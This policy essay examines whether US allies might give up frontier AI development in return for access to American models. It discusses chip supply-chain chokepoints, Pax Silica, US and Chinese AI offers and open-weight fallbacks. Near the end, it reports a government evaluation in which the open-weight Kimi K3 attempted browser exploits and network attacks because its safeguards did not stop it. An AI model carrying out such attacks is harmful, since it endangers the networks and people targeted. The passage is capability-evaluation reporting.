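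An ally's engineers might work around a pledge to forgo frontier AI. The FSX agreement let Japan modify an F-16, and Japanese engineers modified it until it was practically a new aircraft. Such a pledge would similarly let an ally adapt models made elsewhere. Ten rounds of extra training, each using a tenth of the computing that went into the original model, would use as much as the original training, so a limit would have to count all the rounds together.

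The guarantor could also withhold components, and the FSX case suggests that it should choose ones the ally cannot make. Advanced AI chips are more like the fighter's engine than its software, because most allies would need many years to produce equivalents. Withholding training methods would be less effective, since a determined ally could work out many of them.

Developers outside the bargain could also benefit, as South Korean chipmakers did. Some customers choose an allied model to avoid depending on an American one, and they might switch to a Chinese open-weight model if the allied one disappeared. American chip companies would lose the allied developer as a customer, and could lobby against the policy as the computer makers did.

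Trade threats over AI could damage the alliance more than trade threats did in the 1980s. Japan then faced the Soviet Union and had little reason to think the United States would leave. Today several allies doubt American protection, and such threats would strengthen the politicians who want to do without it, perhaps by acquiring nuclear weapons.

Lorell thinks the United States would have had more influence over the FSX if it had put in money and designed an aircraft that its own forces could use. A guarantor could do the same in AI by helping to pay for a model that both governments intended to use. Its engineers would then work inside the project, where they could see what the ally was training and help set the limits. This would cost more than a tariff, but the ally's engineers would have less reason to work around the agreement.

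## What allies can withhold from the AI supply chain

When Japan chose its fighter in 1987, the United States controlled an engine that Japan could not make. In AI, the United States and its allies depend on each other. American companies design the leading AI chips, but they need Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory to produce them. An ally that supplies one of these could withhold it if the United States cut off its access to frontier models.

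Few allies had anything similar to withhold in the nuclear era. Belgium came closest, because the richest known uranium mine was in its colony, the Congo. In 1944 Belgium gave the United States and Britain first claim on the ore in return for a share in any commercial use of the energy. A 1946 US ban on sharing nuclear data delayed most of Belgium's reward until the 1950s. By the end of that decade the United States had plenty of uranium from elsewhere.

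### From silicon to a finished AI chip

A chip begins as a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. A factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up the circuits.

Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML says developing EUV took 17 years and more than €6 billion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

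Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, produce about half of the world's wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Japanese firms also make most of the photoresist for advanced chips, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV. Before a factory can switch to another chemical supplier, it has to test whether the new product spoils its chips.

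TSMC, in Taiwan, then makes the processors. South Korean companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The American company Micron also makes HBM, much of it in Taiwan and Japan.

| Input | Main allied suppliers | Approximate share | What building an alternative has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EUV lithography** | ASML | All sales | 17 years and over €6 billion for ASML itself |
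| **Wafers** | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Half | Three years and $3.5 billion for a Taiwanese company's plant in Texas |
| **Most advanced processors** | TSMC | 90% | Over four years for TSMC's first Arizona factory, part of a $165 billion plan |
| **HBM** | SK Hynix, Samsung | 80% in 2025 | About four years and nearly $4 billion for an SK Hynix packaging plant in Indiana, due in 2028 |

These figures, except ASML's, describe single plants built by companies that already knew how to do the work, so a newcomer would need longer. The plants also move production without replacing the ally's company, and TSMC's Arizona factory still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. But Taiwan's government could stop a shipment from Taiwan much more easily than it could halt production at a factory in Arizona.

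How soon a cutoff would hurt depends on the input. Without new lithography machines, chip factories would keep running on the ones they have, so output might not fall for a year or more. It would fall sooner if ASML also stopped servicing the machines. A halt in memory shipments could delay new AI processors within months, once stocks ran out. The ally would still feel the dispute first, because it could lose access to its AI models within hours, while the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

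### Computing capacity in exchange for access

Serving another AI customer ties up scarce chips, which selling another copy of ordinary software does not, so developers are short of capacity and have little reason to favour foreign buyers. Leicht's *Cut Off* prefers a bargain based on leverage that allies can build themselves. They would offer American companies data-centre sites with cheap or guaranteed electricity in return for a contractual promise of frontier access. If a company broke the promise, the ally could turn off the power and leave it with an expensive building it could not use.

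In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht described the terms in more detail. A large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that could get a gigawatt of capacity running in one to two years would have something valuable to offer. In exchange, any model sold to American businesses would also be sold there.

Leicht would have allies sign deals with the developers rather than with the US government, which tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology deals. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble in December 2025 when American negotiators raised food safety standards. A company with billions of dollars invested in an allied country would also have reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off.

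Such a contract would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. Leicht called that episode a "red herring" because American customers had lost the model too, so they had no advantage. But Leicht said this before Mythos 5 came back for American organisations only, and a promise of equal commercial access would not have covered that model. For restricted models, Leicht thinks allied firms would have to meet American security standards, including checks on their ties to China.

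South Korea's experience suggests this could be the harder condition. The interviewer cited a *Wired* report that the June controls were partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, which American officials alleged had links to China. SK Telecom belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix, the biggest maker of HBM. If the report is right, the group's importance to American chip supplies did not protect it.

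The relatively small amount of computing power that allies can offer also limits their leverage. Leicht points out in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that no group of Western democracies could offer anything remotely comparable to the computing power Anthropic has coming online in the United States, where one campus alone will draw 2.2 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre in an allied country would be useful to such a company, but not essential to its survival. The ally would also have nothing to withhold until the data centre was finished.

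### China as the other customer

A more radical proposal, published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, is for allies to help the United States compete with China. In return, they would expect the same commercial access to American AI as American companies have, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would be prepared to send chips and chipmaking equipment to China in exchange for Chinese models. By the proposal's own account, politicians would not consider this today. Under the proposal, allies would also forgo developing frontier AI themselves and rely on their exports to enforce the exchange.

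At a later stage, allies would ask for kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if access ended. That would answer the objection that a sufficiently advanced United States might no longer need allied supplies. An American government seems very unlikely to agree.

In the interview, Leicht mentions using a similar threat for nearly the opposite purpose, to obtain American chips for an allied frontier project. The allies would offer to keep supplying only the United States if they could buy back some of the finished chips. If refused, they would limit supplies or, in the extreme, hint at selling to China. Leicht would aim the threat at Nvidia as well as the government, because Nvidia would then press Washington to settle.

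### Why the threat is hard to use

American companies make essential parts of the allies' machines. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. Engineers use American software to help design the chips, and every advanced factory uses American equipment. The US government claims authority over many foreign products made with this technology. In 2020 it used that authority to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer.

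Supplying the light source for EUV machines gives the United States a strong defence against allied sales to China, but a much weaker one against a refusal to sell to American buyers. It could block a machine bound for Shanghai by withholding the light source, but it could not make ASML deliver one to Arizona that way. If it stopped supplying light sources altogether, it would soon run short of chips itself. A threat to withhold equipment from the United States would therefore be more believable than a threat to sell it to China.

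The suppliers are also private companies, and they mostly sell to one another. ASML's best machines go largely to Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch embargo aimed at the United States would hurt two other allies first. TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. A government would have to order such a company to refuse its biggest customers, probably under export laws written to keep weapons technology away from enemies.

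Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for protection against China or North Korea. If Taiwan carried out a threat to supply China, it would be arming the state most likely to invade it. The Netherlands is safer, but Leicht warns that Washington could respond to any of the four in unrelated areas, with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. An ally with the stronger position in chips could therefore still lose the wider dispute.

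Japan tried a limited version of this threat in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korea did not give way, and its government paid for domestic alternatives. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a gas used to etch and clean chips, fell by more than 80% within two years, but photoresist for EUV lithography proved much harder to replace. The two governments settled the matter in 2023. A supplier that wants its threat to last has to choose an input the other side cannot replace before the dispute ends.

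### When Washington asked allies to stop selling

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers feared losing their Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so the administration asked the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls. The Netherlands had blocked exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China since 2019, at American urging.

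The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same in September for the more advanced of ASML's older lithography machines. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands announced receiving anything in return.

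In October 2023 the United States claimed control over some of ASML's less advanced machines if they contained any American parts and were going to certain Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules on foreign-made chip equipment. It exempted more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

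The allies that cooperated were rewarded mainly with relief from American rules. They may have wanted the controls for their own security, and the immediate cost was low because Chinese buyers rushed to stock up on equipment they could still get. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. The episode is therefore weak evidence that allies would give up something expensive on request. But they did let Washington decide when to use their chokepoints, and they did not ask for a lasting right to American technology while they had the chance.

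There is some evidence that countries can earn privileges through their place in the supply chain. In the January 2025 ranking of countries, Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States, was in the top tier, above Poland, a treaty ally. Taiwan's role in making the chips probably counted for more than an alliance did.

### What Pax Silica asks and offers

Pax Silica is an American-led agreement to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold the strongest chokepoints, were not among them. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August.

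The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) calls for members to cooperate on investment screening and on protecting sensitive technology. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The full text, published in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, lists frontier models among the areas for partnership. But "endeavor" commits nobody to a particular model or date, and the text does not mention forgoing frontier AI.

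In June 2026, actual policy clearly fell short of the offer. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the EU had joined, while the United States was still withholding Anthropic's best models. Axios quotes A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, as saying that governments were concluding they would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

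Members have gained some practical benefits. At the June summit, the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced Pax Pass, a scheme to ease the movement of valuable AI goods (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). Many governments also signed a separate statement favouring growth over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026).

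On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. It proposes five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI and one on technology security. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan did not. The State Department had said in March that it intended to create a $250 million fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had provided or how much had reached any project.

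Even full funding would be small next to the cost of one advanced factory, and the design matters more. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner and draws on what each does best. This is efficient, but the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans then negotiate one at a time with a government they might want to pressure together. Expanding production in more trusted countries also makes each existing supplier easier to replace.

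### What a chokepoint does to the price of a pledge

In the earlier invented example, an ally that needed eight years to find a substitute for American models was a tempting target. Once the guarantor hardly needed its custom, squeezing it was worth 76 over ten years. Now suppose that the ally can withhold an input, which costs the guarantor 20 a year until it finds another source. If that takes *R* years, and the guarantor puts the chance that the ally will really do it at *w*, squeezing is worth

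76 − 20*Rw*.

If the guarantor could replace the input in three years, the threat would fail even if the ally was certain to act, because the loss would be only 60. If replacement took five years, the ally would have to be more than 76% likely to act. If it took ten, which may be more realistic for EUV machines, 38% would be enough. An ally's threat can therefore work despite doubts that it will act, provided the input takes long enough to replace. But most of the reasons above make the ally less likely to act (lowering *w*), and American investment is shortening the replacement time (*R*).

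A smaller threat might be more believable. Chipmakers often have more orders than they can fill, so an ally could write into an agreement that American customers lose priority if access stops. The companies would still sell everything they made, so they would have less reason to resist. The guarantor would lose time, which matters a lot to developers competing over a few months' lead.

Chokepoints also make the pledge harder to secure. If the Netherlands can trade lithography machines for frontier models, it does not need to give up training its own to get them. A guarantor that also wanted restraint would have to offer something more in return. It would need to offer little to the Netherlands or Taiwan, neither of which is close to building a frontier model, but more to Japan and South Korea, which have national programmes as well as important suppliers.

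France has the opposite problem, with a leading developer, Mistral, but no chokepoint comparable to ASML. French and Dutch interests have begun to overlap because ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025. If European governments bargained together, the Dutch could use their control over ASML's machines to back a French pledge, but they would be risking their most valuable company for a promise about a French one.

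Chokepoints let the few allies that have them demand more for signing an agreement, and they make the agreement easier to enforce. Easier enforcement probably matters more to both sides, because the main obstacle so far has been that allies cannot hold the United States to a promise of access, and few of them would lose much by giving up a frontier programme. But the ally has to obtain the promise before new factories in the United States make its supplies less necessary.

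## What the United States and China can each offer

An ally that dislikes American terms could look to China, the only other country with frontier developers. Chatham House sees an argument for middle powers aligning with either country's technology for "protection", but warns that this does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The United States can offer to defend an ally and sell it frontier models. China has promised to defend only one country, but it lets anyone download some of its best models.

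### Thirty-two allies and one

In June 2023, SIPRI (2023), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, listed 28 NATO members without nuclear weapons that relied on the American nuclear umbrella, plus Australia, Japan and South Korea. Sweden joined NATO the next year, bringing the total to 32 countries.

The number of countries under the US nuclear umbrella is approximate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) refers to "over 30" allies and partners, and notes that the United States has defence commitments to other countries that may or may not be covered. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, and Washington deliberately leaves unclear what it would do if China attacked. New Zealand lost its guarantee in the 1980s. The count excludes Britain and France because they have their own nuclear weapons, although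 the United States has also promised to help defend them.

The 32 are also a poor guide to which countries could build frontier AI. They include Iceland and Montenegro, which are unlikely to train a leading model, but exclude France, where Mistral is based, and the United Arab Emirates.

China has one formal defence commitment, to North Korea. Under their 1961 treaty, each must help the other "by all means at its disposal" if another state attacks it, according to Hiru News' *What is the China-North Korea treaty* (2026). The two governments renewed the treaty in 2021. Lowy Institute's *Xi draws a line on North Korea's alliance demands* notes that Beijing interprets it narrowly, as a commitment to help only if North Korea is the one attacked. It adds that the Chinese account of a recent visit by President Xi Jinping described the partnership as one for Asia. North Korea, which has sent troops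 to fight for Russia in Europe, left that limit out of its account.

China's treaty with North Korea does not provide a nuclear umbrella like the American one. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so it could not threaten nuclear retaliation for a conventional invasion, as the United States did in Europe. The treaty also did not stop North Korea from building its own bomb.

Counting treaties understates China's influence. Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, and Russia depends heavily on Chinese trade, but China has no duty to defend either.

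### Why matching promises would be lopsided

If the United States and China each agreed to persuade their own allies not to train frontier models, the United States would have to negotiate with South Korea, Japan, Canada, Germany, France and Britain, which all have companies or national programmes working on large models. China would have to restrain North Korea, which has no frontier programme.

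Rich and technically advanced allies are usually an advantage to the United States, but they are also the ones able to develop the technology it wants them to forgo. It had the same problem with nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that considered or started weapons programmes from the 1950s to the 1970s. All seven were American allies at the time.

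Under such an agreement, the American government would have to offer its allies protection, access or money in return for their restraint, and would risk quarrelling with them. China would face fewer competitors without conceding anything. American developers would gain customers, but Congress would probably ask what China had given up.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to any AI treaty with China. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party evaded it, and that a country that is behind gains when everyone else slows down. Their evidence that China would cheat is mostly analogy to Germany after the First World War and to the Soviet Union. But their point about enforcement is even stronger here, because outsiders could check whether open societies such as Canada and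 Germany were keeping their pledges far more easily than they could check what China was doing.

Some of the countries that matter most, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have money or engineers but no defence treaty with the United States or China. An agreement based on alliances would not cover them, so the two governments would have to offer them access, chips or investment instead.

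### Soviet nuclear aid to China

China was once a protected ally itself. It signed a defence treaty with the Soviet Union in 1950, and in October 1957 Moscow secretly agreed to help it build nuclear weapons and supply a sample bomb. Soviet engineers helped China start building a uranium enrichment plant. In June 1959, while negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, the Soviet government said it would not deliver the sample bomb. It recalled its specialists in 1960. China finished the work alone and in October 1964 tested a bomb made with uranium from that plant.

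Moscow had not asked China to forgo the bomb in exchange for help, so the episode does not test the bargain proposed for AI, but it does show the danger of ending help partway through. By 1960 the Soviet Union had given China much of what it needed to build a bomb, and by withdrawing its help had given it a new reason not to rely on anyone else. Similarly, a guarantor that trained an ally's engineers and filled its data centres with chips, then cut off access to its models, could leave the ally with both more ability and more reason to build its own frontier AI. An ally that had only used models over the internet would have much less to build on.

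### The American exports programme

The main American offer in AI is a sales programme, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Companies had to form consortia able to supply a complete system of chips, data centres, data pipelines, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reported 78 applications. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. By then the programme had become the American SI (for "Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

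*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the chosen groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the groups will receive faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) notes that selection brings government support but no export contract. It counts only 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one group. A second route, which opened to applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the whole system.

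According to GPPi, the call for proposals specifies that at least 51% of the hardware's value should in principle be American, and that the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Consortia may not use Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department can let a foreign "national champion" supply the model, but only in its home country. Mistral could therefore supply the model in a package for France but not for Germany.

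That last rule comes closer than anything else in the programme to holding back an allied developer. Mistral can still train whatever it likes, but outside France the rule makes government help available to packages led by American models and not to those led by Mistral's. If Mistral earns less abroad as a result, it will have less to spend on its next model.

It is unclear how much the US AI exports programme adds to ordinary trade. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use it as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would make anyway. If an ally could buy the same system without the programme, offering the system through it would not persuade the ally to give anything up.

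### What "sovereign AI" means in the American offer

American officials present these packages as a way to get "sovereign AI". In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the science adviser Michael Kratsios defines real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". Consensus Drift's *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports* quotes him telling Congress that the programme should help countries develop sovereign capabilities "with American technology".

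A buyer can decide how to configure the system, what rules govern its use and where its data stays. But CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that the chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American in origin or under American control, even when a local company builds and runs the data centre. The ally therefore has limited inference sovereignty, because it runs the model at home but may still depend on a foreign company for updates, replacement chips and permission.

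Many governments define AI sovereignty very differently from the United States. CNAS reports that delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defined it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Few of these countries could achieve that, but it is what they say they want. The gap between what these buyers say they want and what the United States offers widened in June, when Washington ordered Anthropic to deny its best models to foreigners. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the order undercut the government's own export strategy.

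The programme could still become part of a bargain over frontier AI. GPPi suggests that the United States might reserve restricted technology for countries that buy all their AI technology from American companies, or offer concessions on other issues to countries that choose American over domestic AI. Asking those buyers not to train frontier models would go further, and would contradict Kratsios, who has told them they can have their own sovereign models.

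### What China offers

China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models, which a government can download without signing anything. Chinese state banks have also lent money for telecoms networks and data centres abroad, usually built with Chinese equipment. In 2021, for example, Senegal opened a government data centre with Huawei equipment, paid for partly by a Chinese loan. China would find it harder to supply advanced AI chips for such data centres, because American export controls limit its supply and its own developers are short of them.

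The newest part of China's offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

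The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement in November, making China the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation plans to focus on practical partnerships and on building skills in developing countries. China has separately promised those countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

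These offers appeal most to countries that America's alliances do not cover. GPPi expects much of the American export effort to go to contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, and Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO. None of these countries is close to training a frontier model, so the two powers are competing more to win customers and influence than to secure restraint. For Japan or Germany, WAICO membership would not replace American troops, though they might well want the models.

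### Open-weight models as a fallback

An ally that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Relying on American access is then safer, because losing that access would do less damage, but the access is also less valuable as an inducement.

In the earlier invented example, access to the guarantor's models brought the ally economic gains worth 40. Suppose that the ally sees a 70% chance of keeping that access. Without a fallback, the offer is worth 28. Now suppose that a free open-weight model would bring gains of 30. The ally gets 40 if its access lasts and 30 if it does not, or 37 on average. But it could have had 30 without any agreement, so the guarantor's offer adds only 7. If *s* is the chance that access lasts and *F* is the value of the free model, the offer adds

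*s*(40 − *F*).

The fallback leaves the guarantor with less to offer, but the ally also needs less persuading because it gives up less by making a pledge. If developing at home would bring gains of 70, an ally with no fallback gives up 42 by buying access instead, while an ally with a fallback gives up 33. A national developer would also find it harder to earn the full 70 if its customers could download a rival model for free.

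How good a fallback is depends on the task. An older model may be almost as useful for summarising documents, but not for defending a network against attackers who have the newest one. The July 2026 British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, measured the gap in cyber attack skills. Besides the browser flaws, testers used a simulated company network, weakly defended, that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

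| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| **Browser flaws exploited to run any program** | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| **Average progress through the 32-step network attack** | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| **Network attacks completed** | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 still improved on earlier open-weight models. It scored 32% overall on the browser test, compared with 24% for the previous best, though a score from one set of 41 tasks is imprecise. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so anyone who downloads it also gets those abilities.

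In an October coding test, Mistral's open-weight Large 4 also scored well below Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Developers have released newer models since July, so the cyber figures are dated. Both tests suggest that an ally falling back on open weights would still have a useful model, but one much less capable on the hardest work.

Nobody can revoke an open-weight model that has already been downloaded, but governments can interfere with access to later releases. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. In July, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 founders and companies asked the White House to keep them available. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a separate statement in defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. If the United States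 extended such restrictions to its allies, it would control their access to both the American models they mainly rely on and the Chinese models they would use as a fallback. An ally could reduce that risk by using Mistral's models as well as Chinese ones.

In an agreement with the United States, China could offer to limit the open-weight models its companies publish. It has almost no allies to restrain, but these models spread near-frontier AI. If Beijing limited their publication while Washington limited what its allies trained, the exchange would be more even and dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly. But the allies would lose future fallback models just as they gave up the right to train their own, so they would have good reason to demand firmer promises of access to American models before they agreed.
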